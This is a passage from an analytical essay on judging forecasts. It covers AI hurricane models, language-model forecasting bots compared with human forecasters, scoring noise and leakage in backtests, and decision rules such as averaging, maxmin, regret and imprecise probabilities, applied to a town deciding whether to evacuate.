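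But DeepMind's forecast could have been right by luck. If the storm had an even chance of going to either place, one of the models was going to look accurate either way. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, calls AI models a "black box" and says that forecasters don't know why one gets a forecast right or wrong. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell whether the reason for DeepMind's success with Isaias will apply to the next storm.

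After the storm, researchers could rerun the European model from slightly different versions of Tuesday's weather. If almost none of the simulated storms reached the Panhandle, the miss would more likely be due to a fault in the model than to chance.

The 2025 season's figures put a rough upper limit on how much forecast error is due to chance. At 72 hours, DeepMind's average error was 123 km, about a third smaller than the European physics-based model's. If both models had much the same starting information, at least that third of the European model's error was avoidable. A forecaster in 2024 might have blamed chance for errors that DeepMind's model removed a year later. These figures don't show how much of DeepMind's remaining error is due to chance.

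A record of disagreements would be more informative than either. Suppose forecasters collected 20 storms on which DeepMind and the physics-based models had disagreed in the same way as they did over Isaias. If DeepMind was closer on 18 of them, the physics-based models would have a bias that forecasters could correct for in the consensus. If each side was closer on ten, and nothing forecasters could observe beforehand distinguished the two groups of storms, they would have good reason to treat both sides as equally likely to be closer the next time, though a new instrument might later reveal a difference between the groups.

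Collecting 20 such storms could take many seasons, and the models would change in the meantime. Conventional models get updates once a year at best, according to Lowry, while AI models can get them within months or even weeks. Google DeepMind has released the code and weights for the version that ran in the 2025 season, so researchers could run that same version on other storms to find more splits. Only storms outside its training data would provide a fair test, and it trained on nearly 5,000 past storms, so few may be left.

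## Forecasting tournaments and checks made before the outcome

Hurricane forecasters could wait many seasons for 20 storms on which their models disagree in the same way. Entrants in forecasting tournaments build up a record faster because they answer hundreds of questions about politics, business and other events, and most of these questions are settled within months. Most of the AI entrants are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They read the news and give a probability, much as a human forecaster would.

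### How well language models forecast

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI forecasters, or bots, and its Pros, who are people with strong forecasting records. Its spring 2026 contest had 173 bots, 62 run by Metaculus and the rest by outside developers. There were 297 questions, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and their forecasts were hidden so that the bots couldn't copy them. The organisers then compared the Pros' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

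Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the Pros in that contest and five others:

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

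A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well. The scale is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, −20 means, for example, that the bots gave the actual outcome a 41% probability when the Pros gave it 50%. The 2026 results are too close to show which team was better. Individual Pros still looked stronger than individual bots in the summer, taking the top four places and six of the top ten in a joint ranking. The result also depends on which bots are included, as a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1.

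On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup gives the most points to whoever is closest to the right answer for longest. This may help bots, because they can check the news constantly.

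A single tournament win is weak evidence of skill. If the strongest entrants were all equally good and half of them were bots, a bot would win half the time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes recent successes in such tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", although its author works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring Cup.

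The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. Its test of the leading system gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data didn't rule out equal accuracy. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection seems fair. It also pointed to the Pros' large leads at Metaculus, but these had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

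The best bots are now probably about as good as strong human forecasters on questions that will be settled within a few months. It is much harder to tell how close either group comes to the best possible forecasts.

### The unknown best score

Suppose an event has a true chance p, given everything a forecaster could find out in time, and the forecaster gives it a probability f. The expected squared error is

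p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term remains even if the forecast is perfect, and the second comes from the forecaster's mistake. We can estimate the total from a record of outcomes, but not the size of each term, because nobody knows p.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, reports scores for 57 questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The market prices had a Brier score of 0.100. A forecaster would get about the same score by giving every event in a group an 11% chance if 11% of them happened. No forecast could reliably do better if each event really had an 11% chance, but a better forecaster could have scored close to zero if facts that someone could have found already determined which events would happen. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on the same questions,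 so some of the market's error was probably avoidable, but nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' error was.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, say that social systems are predictable only up to a limit, but that nobody yet knows where that limit is. Twin simulations like those meteorologists use wouldn't settle the question, because no equations describe elections or wars well enough to make the results convincing.

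The Hindustan Times suggests that if AI forecasters keep improving, they may reveal the limit on how predictable events are. But their scores might also stop improving because of the information they have. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) reports that language models of three sizes, trained to forecast from short news summaries, all levelled off at about the same score. With longer summaries they improved somewhat, and a larger model improved much more. The plateau therefore came at least partly from the summaries, and treating it as the limit on how predictable the events were would have been a mistake.

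### How slowly outcomes separate forecasters

Suppose every question in a tournament has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster always gives 70% and another always gives 60%. When an event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, the errors are 0.49 and 0.36, so the better forecaster loses 0.13. The average gain is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

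The gain on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.092, so the standard error of the average over n independent questions is 0.092/√n. The advantage of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 340. Even then, the measured advantage would fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance.

In a tournament with 50 questions, the worse forecaster would finish ahead about 22% of the time. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, cites a similar figure: a noisy forecaster has a 24% chance of finishing ahead of a perfect one over 50 questions.

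If one forecast is correct and the other is off by a gap g, the number of questions needed is about 16p(1 − p)/g². Halving the gap from ten percentage points to five raises that number from about 340 to more than 1,300. Real tournaments need even more questions, because questions about the same war or election are not independent.

Models A and B are much further apart than the 60% and 70% forecasters. A strike tonight would favour model A by 16 to 1, while a single event that happens favours the 70% forecaster by only 7 to 6. If model A's 80% were correct for storms like this, the formula suggests that about five storms would be enough to tell the two models apart. But the town has to decide before it knows the outcome of any of them, including tonight's.

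### Learning from single outcomes

Developers face the same noise when they train a language model to forecast, since each past event gives them one outcome and no true probability. Levy tested how much this matters, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. A small language model had to give each answer, and Levy trained it in three ways:

- In the first version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer, as if someone could look up the true probability of an event.
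- In the second, Levy treated the correct answer as a probability and drew a single outcome from it. If the answer was 60, there was a 60% chance of scoring the model against 100 and a 40% chance of scoring it against 0.
- The third version rewarded only the correct format, so the model learned nothing about the answers.

After about 500 problems, the first version was correct about 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. Repeated runs of the second version averaged about 65%, so feedback from single outcomes was usually worse than no feedback.

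This can happen because the training method generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above average. If the correct answer is 60 and the draw gives 100, 75 scores better than 60, so the method reinforces the worse answer. These errors should cancel out over enough problems, but 500 may be far too few.

Levy added a note in October 2026 that weakens the result. The method divided each reward by the spread of rewards among the answers, and other researchers had since found that removing this step improves calibration. Chandak and colleagues left out the division when they trained a larger model on about 52,000 questions with single outcomes, and the model's accuracy and calibration both improved. Single outcomes can therefore teach a model to forecast, though it seems to need very many of them.

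Scoring forecasts against outcomes is less useful for teaching a model how firmly to hold a forecast. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, point out that a well-supported 60% and a very tentative 60% get the same score whatever the outcome. They therefore also trained their system on the spread of human forecasts for each question. The resulting measure of uncertainty predicted errors better than language models' stated confidence. It could still fail on a question where people agree but are wrong.

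### Skill that depends on the question

A forecaster with a good overall record can still be weak in one subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four language models 150 questions about events in 2025, without access to the news. The models answered 84–88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, but only 40–56% of the finance questions. With only 25 questions per subject, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

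Lu found a smaller difference in the same direction on 464 questions from 2024, where 11 of 12 models had better Brier scores on politics than on economics. Finance questions may be harder to predict better than chance. One of Karkar and Chopra's questions was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a particular day, and even the best possible score on such questions may be poor.

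The models' Brier scores are harder to trust than their accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average would have been at most 0.34. The researchers asked the models for a "confidence" and scored it as the probability of "yes", so they may have counted some confident and correct answers of "no" as confident mistakes.

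Adding news articles had mixed effects. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%. One question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. A model without news took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered "yes", but when given news it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered "no".

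### Checking that forecasts fit together

Some errors can be detected before the outcome is known. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Paleka and others on whether a language model's related forecasts are logically consistent. It gives the example of a model that fails by assigning both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election.

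If two forecasts each give a different party a 60% chance of winning the same election, they can't both be right, because at most one party can win and the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who trusted both forecasts would pay 60 cents for each of two contracts that pay a dollar if the named party wins, spending $1.20 to get back at most $1. Changing both forecasts to 50% would improve the Brier score whichever party won, because the squared errors would add up to 0.50 instead of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

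Other inconsistencies take more work to find. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, a 20% chance of recession if it does, and a 40% chance of recession if it doesn't. The overall chance of recession must then be

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%.

If the model gives 45% when asked directly about a recession, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, but the check can't identify which. Changing the 45% to 30% would make the forecasts consistent even if 45% was accurate.

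Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens, deserve particular suspicion. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A town choosing between actions needs conditional forecasts, and it will never observe what would have happened under the action it rejects.

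Training can make forecasts more consistent, as Chandak and colleagues found for long-term predictions. However, consistency can't settle the dispute over the storm, because each model's probabilities add up to 100%. Model A gives an 80% chance of a strike and a 20% chance of a miss, while model B gives 5% and 95%.

### Tests on past events and leaked answers

Developers can check a language model's forecasts immediately by testing it on events that happened after its training data ended. This is called backtesting, and it works only if nothing the model reads reveals the answers.

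Leaks can be hard to spot. Chandak and colleagues explain that search engines can return articles updated after publication, and that even the ranking of results can reflect later events. A question written from a news story may also contain hints of the answer. To limit these leaks, they used fixed monthly snapshots of the news, removed the hints they found, and gave the model only articles from at least a month before each answer was due. Karkar and Chopra found that their search tool sometimes returned articles from after their cutoff date.

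Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know.

Small leaks matter because the leading forecasters' scores are close. The synthesis describes AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. If leaks removed the system's usual error on 3% of the questions, they would account for its entire lead. The developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of search results, and one question can involve many results.

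Careful researchers may be able to keep leaks small. Lu collected the news for 130 questions on the day each one opened, when nobody could know the answer. The models did about as well on these as on questions for which Lu had gathered the news afterwards.

Even a test without leaks can overstate a model's skill. Hindustan Times notes that developers can rerun a bot on the same past questions as often as they like, which no human forecaster could do. If they try 20 equally good versions and keep the one with the best score, that score will be partly due to luck.

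### Records on nearer questions

People who can't test a ten-year forecast can look at the forecaster's record over shorter periods. There is some evidence that skill extends to longer forecasts. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But the Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test over several years.

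Two forecasters can have identical short-term records and disagree sharply about the long term. Suppose both give a dam a 1% chance of failing in each month of the coming year. One expects the risk to stay the same after that, while the other expects repairs to remove it. Over ten years, the first forecaster gives a 70% chance of failure and the second gives 11%. Because their forecasts for the first year are identical, they will score equally that year whatever happens to the dam.

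### Comparing a forecaster with other forecasters

Comparing a forecast with a market price or with other people's forecasts is quick. But until the outcome is known, a forecaster who copies the others will look better than one who knows something they don't.

Copying is a concern on ForecastBench because many entrants see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and that none demonstrably did better, after allowing for the number of tests. This comparison was somewhat harsh because it used the price on the due date, which is more accurate than the one entrants saw. But the benchmark's own models also did worse than the price they were given, scoring 68.1 when submitting it unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Without a price, they scored 51.5, on a scale where always answering 50% scores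 50.

Aiming for agreement with human forecasters can also make forecasts worse. Metaculus tuned the instructions for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to those of the site's users. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the new instructions produced closer agreement than the old ones, but on about 350 live questions they scored 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the old ones.

Levy trained small models on real events, using prices from the prediction market Polymarket in place of true probabilities. The trained models' forecasts were closer to these prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were, though Sonnet is a much larger model. This is evidence that the small models learned to match the market, which makes them more accurate only to the extent that the market is right.

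A forecaster who disagrees with the market may be right. Good Judgment says that before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 decision, its superforecasters put the probability of an interest rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates. Anyone who had used the market as the standard before the decision would have counted the difference as an error by the superforecasters. However, their squared error was lower than the market's by less than 0.01, and this was a single decision.

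### Passing every check and being wrong

Suppose a language model gives the governing party a 90% chance of winning an election and the opposition 10%, so its forecasts are consistent. Its developers tested it on past elections without leaking the results to it, and parties to which it gave a 90% chance won nine times out of ten. It has also done well on shorter-term questions, such as what the next month's polls would show. The market price is 88%, and most other bots give similar forecasts.

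All these forecasters rely on the same polls, and this year the pollsters are failing to reach a group of voters who strongly favour the opposition. With those voters included, the governing party's chance is 40%. The backtest couldn't reveal the problem because pollsters did reach these voters in earlier elections. Questions about next month's polls can't reveal it either, since those polls will miss the same people. Nor can comparisons with the traders and other bots, which have made the same mistake.

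Levy gives a real example of models following a bad source. One question was whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. A news summary wrongly treated the matter as already settled, and a model gave "yes" a probability of 100% while the market price implied 0.6%. The market price exposed the mistake, presumably because the traders weren't relying on the same summary.

To check the election forecast before the vote, someone would need a source that doesn't share the pollsters' fault, such as a door-to-door survey of the voters they missed. If nobody carries one out, the forecast can be tested only once officials have counted the votes. An opposition win would then favour a forecast of 40% over the model's 90% by six to one.

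## Decision theory: choosing when both forecasts remain plausible

The town may reach its deadline without an observation that distinguishes model A from model B. It then has to act without knowing whether the chance of a strike is 80% or 5%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and two towns with the same forecasts and losses can act differently if they follow different rules.

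Suppose the town has three options. It can evacuate, prepare by putting up flood barriers and opening shelters, or do nothing. The losses are on a scale where a strike on an unprotected town costs 100:

| Option | Loss if the storm strikes | Loss if it misses | Expected loss if model A is right | Expected loss if model B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare | 36 | 6 | 30 | 7.5 |
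| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 80 | 5 |

For example, if model A is right, preparing has an expected loss of 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 6 = 30. A town that trusted model A would evacuate, and one that trusted model B would do nothing. Preparing has an expected loss only 10 higher than the best option's under model A and 2.5 higher under model B. Planners would call it a robust option if the town can accept an expected loss of 30.

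### Averaging the forecasts

If the town gives the models equal weight, its pooled probability of a strike is 42.5%. The expected loss is then 20 for evacuating, 18.75 for preparing and 42.5 for doing nothing, so the town prepares.

The best-known argument for acting on a single probability comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven conditions acts as if they had a probability for every event and were minimising their expected loss. The most disputed condition is part of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. His example was a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. If he would buy it knowing the Democrat would win, and would also buy it knowing the Republican would win, he should buy it without knowing who will win. The principle doesn't directly settle the town's choice, because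 what the town would do depends on which model it knew to be right.

Savage's theorem also doesn't determine how much weight to give each model, and the decision depends heavily on that. The town should do nothing if model A gets less than about 5% of the weight, prepare if it gets between 5% and 56%, and evacuate if it gets more. With equal weights the town should prepare, but 50% is close to the threshold for evacuating.

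Past results could supply the weights, but someone has to decide which results are relevant. In the invented record of 100 nights, the models disagreed on four, and the combined outcomes of those four favoured neither model. A town that started with equal weights would keep them and prepare. If it instead counted only the two nights that looked like tonight, when one storm struck and one missed, the results would favour model A by about 3.4 to 1 (0.8 × 0.2 against 0.05 × 0.95). Model A's weight would rise to 77%, and the town would evacuate, even though two nights are very little evidence.

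Averaging has another problem when people disagree about the losses as well as the probabilities. Suppose two council members are deciding whether to close the harbour. One trusts model A and thinks closing it would gain 10 if the storm strikes and lose 10 if it misses. The other trusts model B and thinks closing it would lose 10 if the storm strikes and gain 10 if it misses. Both favour closing it, with expected gains of 6 and 9. But averaging their probabilities and their values gives an expected gain of zero, so the council would be indifferent to a proposal that both members support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites a proof that no compromise of this kind can always respect unanimous preferences unless it adopts one member's probabilities and values.

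### Guarding against the worse forecast

A more cautious town could find each option's highest expected loss under any forecast it takes seriously, then choose the option where that figure is lowest. The figure is 20 for evacuating, 30 for preparing and 80 for doing nothing, so the town would evacuate. This rule derives from the work of the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1950 that minimising the maximum loss seemed generally reasonable when the probabilities of the different possibilities are unknown or don't exist.

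The strongest support for this kind of caution comes from an example by Daniel Ellsberg, the American analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one marble, and each of these bets pays the same prize:

| Bet on | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
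| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, while the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both of those bets. But both preferences make sense for someone who compares the bets by their lowest possible chances of winning.

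Savage thought his conditions were rational because people who considered them carefully would want to follow them. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) disputed this, arguing that many reasonable people depart from the conditions deliberately and in an orderly way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest a simpler explanation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people treat the bets as if somebody might have rigged the urn, since a stranger who offers a bet often knows something they don't. If they are right, the way people bet on the urn is no reason for the town to evacuate, because nobody can rig a storm.

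Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, showed which preferences lead to the cautious rule. Their central condition is that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. Such a mixture can be a hedge. In Ellsberg's urn, a gambler who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on blue or yellow has exactly a one in three chance of winning, however many of the marbles are blue. Together with some more ordinary conditions, the central condition implies that the person acts as if they had a set of probabilities in mind and judged each option by the worst of them. Anyone who follows the rule also satisfies the conditions.

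The rule's main weakness is that the theorem doesn't determine which forecasts belong in the set. Suppose 99 models gave the storm a 5% chance and one gave it 80%. Equal pooling would give 5.75%, and the town would do nothing. Under the cautious rule, the town would still evacuate because of the one high forecast. Wald's rule has also been used for games against an opponent who gains whatever the player loses. Expecting the worst makes sense against such an opponent, but a storm's track doesn't depend on what the town decides.

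Gärdenfors and Sahlin suggested rating how reliable each probability is, discarding those below a threshold and applying the cautious rule to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* retells their example of three tennis matches. In one, the players are known to be evenly matched. In another, nobody has heard of either player. In the third, one player is much better, but nobody knows which. The third match resembles the town's problem because the most reliable probabilities are near the extremes and the least reliable are in the middle. Discarding unreliable forecasts would solve the problem of the lone model among 100, but if model A is close to the threshold, raising the threshold slightly could switch the town from evacuating to doing nothing.

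The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that averages an option's worst and best results, giving the worst more weight the more pessimistic the decision maker is. In the town's case, no option has a higher expected loss under model B than under model A, so the worst result is always model A's. A town with 50% pessimism would make the same choice as one that gave model A half the weight, and nobody could tell from its choice whether it was pessimistic or believed model A.

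### Minimising regret

Under the cautious rule, the town ignores how much it would waste by evacuating if model B were right. Savage suggested a rule that takes this waste into account. For each model, an option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss the town could have had if that model were right. The town chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

If model A is right, the best option has an expected loss of 20, so the regret is 0 for evacuating, 10 for preparing and 60 for doing nothing. If model B is right, the best option has an expected loss of 5, and the regrets are 15, 2.5 and 0, in the same order. The greatest regret is therefore 15 for evacuating, 10 for preparing and 60 for doing nothing. The town prepares because that option has the smallest of these, and it doesn't need to choose any weights.

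However, an option that the town would never take can change its decision. Suppose an insurer offers the town a policy that costs 30 and pays 45 if the storm strikes. Evacuating with the policy would mean a loss of 5 in a strike and 50 in a miss, so the expected loss is 14 if model A is right and 47.75 if model B is. The best possible result under model A has improved from 20 to 14, which adds 6 to the regret of every other option if model A is right:

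| Option | Regret if model A is right | Regret if model B is right | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Prepare | 16 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Do nothing | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Evacuate with insurance | 0 | 42.75 | 42.75 |

The town now evacuates and does not buy the insurance. If the insurer withdrew the offer, the town would go back to preparing, although it was never going to buy the policy and nothing about the storm had changed. Defenders could reply that regret does depend on what else someone could have done. That seems a fair description of how people feel, but it is an awkward basis for public policy, because anyone who draws up the list of options can influence the result by adding one.

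### Keeping more than one probability

Some philosophers and statisticians think the town's beliefs should be represented by a set of probabilities, often called imprecise probabilities, rather than a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. Every member gives heads 50% if the coin is known to be fair, but their opinions range from 0 to 100% if nobody knows the coin's bias.

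Someone who uses single probabilities would assign 50% to both coins. Defenders of this approach answer that the difference between the coins appears when new evidence arrives, because a few tosses should change someone's opinion of the unknown coin much more than their opinion of the fair one. Likewise, a strike tonight would change the town's forecast for the next similar storm only if the 42.5% comes from doubt about the models. But this difference gives someone who minimizes expected loss no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin, so it doesn't explain the choices in Ellsberg's example.

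A wide range of probabilities can come from conflicting evidence as well as from a lack of it. Two equally reliable witnesses might disagree about which way a coin is biased. The town is in a similar position with models A and B.

The American philosopher Isaac Levi held that someone undecided between two probabilities should also consider every weighted average of them, since any of these might turn out to resolve the conflict. He allowed an option only if it had the lowest expected loss under at least one probability in the set. If the town considered only 80% and 5%, it could not choose to prepare, because preparing is not the best option under either. Preparing is best under some of the averages, so including them allows the town to choose any of its three options.

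The statistician Peter Walley favoured a more permissive test, which excludes an option only if another one does better under every probability in the set. It would rule out tossing a coin to decide between evacuating and doing nothing, because preparing has a lower expected loss whatever the probability of a strike. But it would permit all three of the original options, which critics call paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that one reason for introducing sets of probabilities was to represent such indecision, because sometimes the evidence doesn't favour any one option.

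Complete open-mindedness also makes it impossible to learn. Suppose the town allows every possible weight on model A, from 0 to 100%. A strike would raise nearly all the weights, but they would still cover the whole range, and later evidence wouldn't narrow it. If the town instead starts with weights from 10% to 90%, a strike narrows the range to between 64% and 99%. Walley accepted that learning from total ignorance is impossible, and recommended starting with a nearly uninformative set of weights.

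### Two bets and a certain profit

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have a single probability even when that seems far too precise. In one of the paper's examples, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and it is hard to see why anyone should give a particular probability to the next object being toothpaste.

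His argument uses two bets, which here can be about the storm. Someone tells the town about both in advance and then offers them one straight after the other:

- The miss bet wins $15 if the storm misses and loses $10 if it strikes.
- The strike bet wins $15 if the storm strikes and loses $10 if it misses.

A town that accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. Refusing both gains nothing, so Elga says that no rational person who cared only about money would refuse both. Anyone with a single probability for a strike will accept at least one, because the miss bet is attractive if that probability is below 60% and the strike bet is attractive if it is above 40%. But a town whose probabilities run from 5% to 80% has no clear reason to accept either bet, and it will refuse both if it judges each separately by its worst expected result.

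Elga rejects several ways to repair the theory. The town could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 42.5%, but then it might as well have a single probability. It could become more confident of a strike after refusing the miss bet, but it would have learned nothing about the weather. Or it could treat refusing both bets as an irrational sequence, even though each refusal is acceptable alone. Elga objects that the strike bet offers the same money whether or not someone has already refused the miss bet, so a person who cares only about money should be free to treat it the same way in both cases.

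In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replies that Elga hasn't established his conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler and, separately, Sahlin and Weirich found a kind of decision rule for sets of probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. They defend rules that allow someone to refuse both bets, and think Chandler's preferred rule gives strange results in other cases.

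Looking ahead can also lead a town to accept both bets. Elga lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that permit refusing both, but consider a town that applies the rule to its total winnings. It can foresee that if it accepts the miss bet, it will accept the strike bet too, because adding the strike bet replaces a possible loss with a certain gain of $5. If it refuses the miss bet, it will also refuse the strike bet and win nothing. It therefore accepts both, and it never has to follow a plan that it no longer wants to carry out.

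This is probably the most practical answer to Elga, but it requires the town to know which decisions are coming.

### What it is worth to learn which model is right

For a single immediate choice, a town that wants the lowest expected loss needs only the pooled forecast of 42.5%. The source of the uncertainty matters when the town can learn something before it acts.

Suppose the town could find out which model is right. It would evacuate if model A were right, with a loss of 20, and do nothing if model B were right, with an expected loss of 5. With equal weights, the average is 12.5. Without this knowledge, the town's expected loss is 18.75, so the knowledge is worth 6.25. If both models had given 42.5% and the remaining uncertainty were pure chance, finding out which was right would be worth nothing, because the town would prepare in either case.

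*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends measuring uncertainty by expected loss. By that measure, the town's uncertainty is 18.75, and learning which model is right would remove a third of it. The entropy formula attributed about half of the uncertainty to not knowing which model is right, but its result did not depend on what the town could do.

A buoy reading would probably only hint at the right model. The table shows how much the reading is worth if it points to the right model with a given reliability:

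| Reliability of the reading | Expected loss after the reading | Value of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 18.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 18.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 16.00 | 2.75 |
| 100% | 12.50 | 6.25 |

A reading with 55% reliability is worthless because the town would prepare regardless of the result. These values also assume that one of the two models is right. If neither is, a reading that seems to confirm model B could lead the town to do nothing when the true chance of a strike is well above 5%.

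The same knowledge is worth very different amounts under the other rules. A town that minimises its worst expected loss wouldn't pay anything to learn which model is right, because its worst case is a loss of 20 with or without that knowledge. A town that minimises regret would pay up to 10, the greatest regret it faces if it prepares without knowing.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes someone who minimizes expected loss worse off on average. This can fail for people who use sets of probabilities. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, a gambler knows nothing about whether a claim is true. Someone writes the claim and its denial on opposite sides of a fair coin, with the true one on the heads side, and paints over the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, the gambler's probability for heads is 50%. The coin then lands with the claim showing.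 It has landed heads only if the claim is true, so the gambler's probability for heads now ranges from 0 to 100%. The range would be the same if the denial were showing.

A gambler who judges bets by the worst case would value a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents before looking at the coin and at nothing afterwards, and so would pay not to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the widening is less strange than it seems, because people who disagree about the claim would reasonably come to disagree about the coin. It reports that Bradley and Steele have since found that Good's result still partly holds in one sense.

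### Waiting and reversible steps

Waiting is useful only if the town could learn something that would change its decision. Suppose an observation at midnight will show which model is right. If the losses stay the same until then, waiting lowers the expected loss from 18.75 to 12.5. If the loss from a late evacuation is 28 instead of 20, the expected loss from waiting is 16.5. Even if the roads close and evacuation becomes impossible, it is 17.5, because the town can still prepare if model A is right and skip preparing if model B is. But if midnight is also too late to prepare, the expected loss from waiting is 42.5.

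The town can also pay to be able to evacuate later. Suppose chartering buses now costs 2 and allows an evacuation at midnight on the original terms. The expected loss is 2 + 12.5 = 14.5, lower than for any option in the original table. If the observation were only 80% reliable, the total would be 18, still slightly lower than for preparing at once. At 60% reliability it would be 20.25, and the buses would no longer be worth chartering.

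If both models gave 42.5% and nothing useful would arrive before the deadline, the 2 spent on chartering the buses would be wasted. A town that knew only the pooled probability therefore couldn't tell whether to charter them. It would also need to know how far that probability was likely to move by midnight, and in which direction each possible observation would move it.

### A hundred towns with the same two models

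The source of the uncertainty also matters when many decisions depend on the same models. For example, two towns might face separate storms that both models treat as independent. Model A gives each town an 80% chance of being struck, and model B gives each a 5% chance. The probability that both towns are struck is therefore 64% under model A and 0.25% under model B, so the pooled probability is about 32%. But multiplying the two towns' pooled probabilities gives only 0.425 × 0.425, or 18%.

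The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this effect as an objection to averaging, because the average loses the independence that both forecasters accepted. But if the weights express doubt about which model is right, the dependence is correct. A strike on one town is evidence for model A, so it should raise the probability of a strike on the other.

With 100 towns, the expected number of strikes is 42.5 whatever the source of the uncertainty, but the spread is very different. If each town has an independent 42.5% chance, the variance is

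100 × 0.425 × 0.575 ≈ 24.4,

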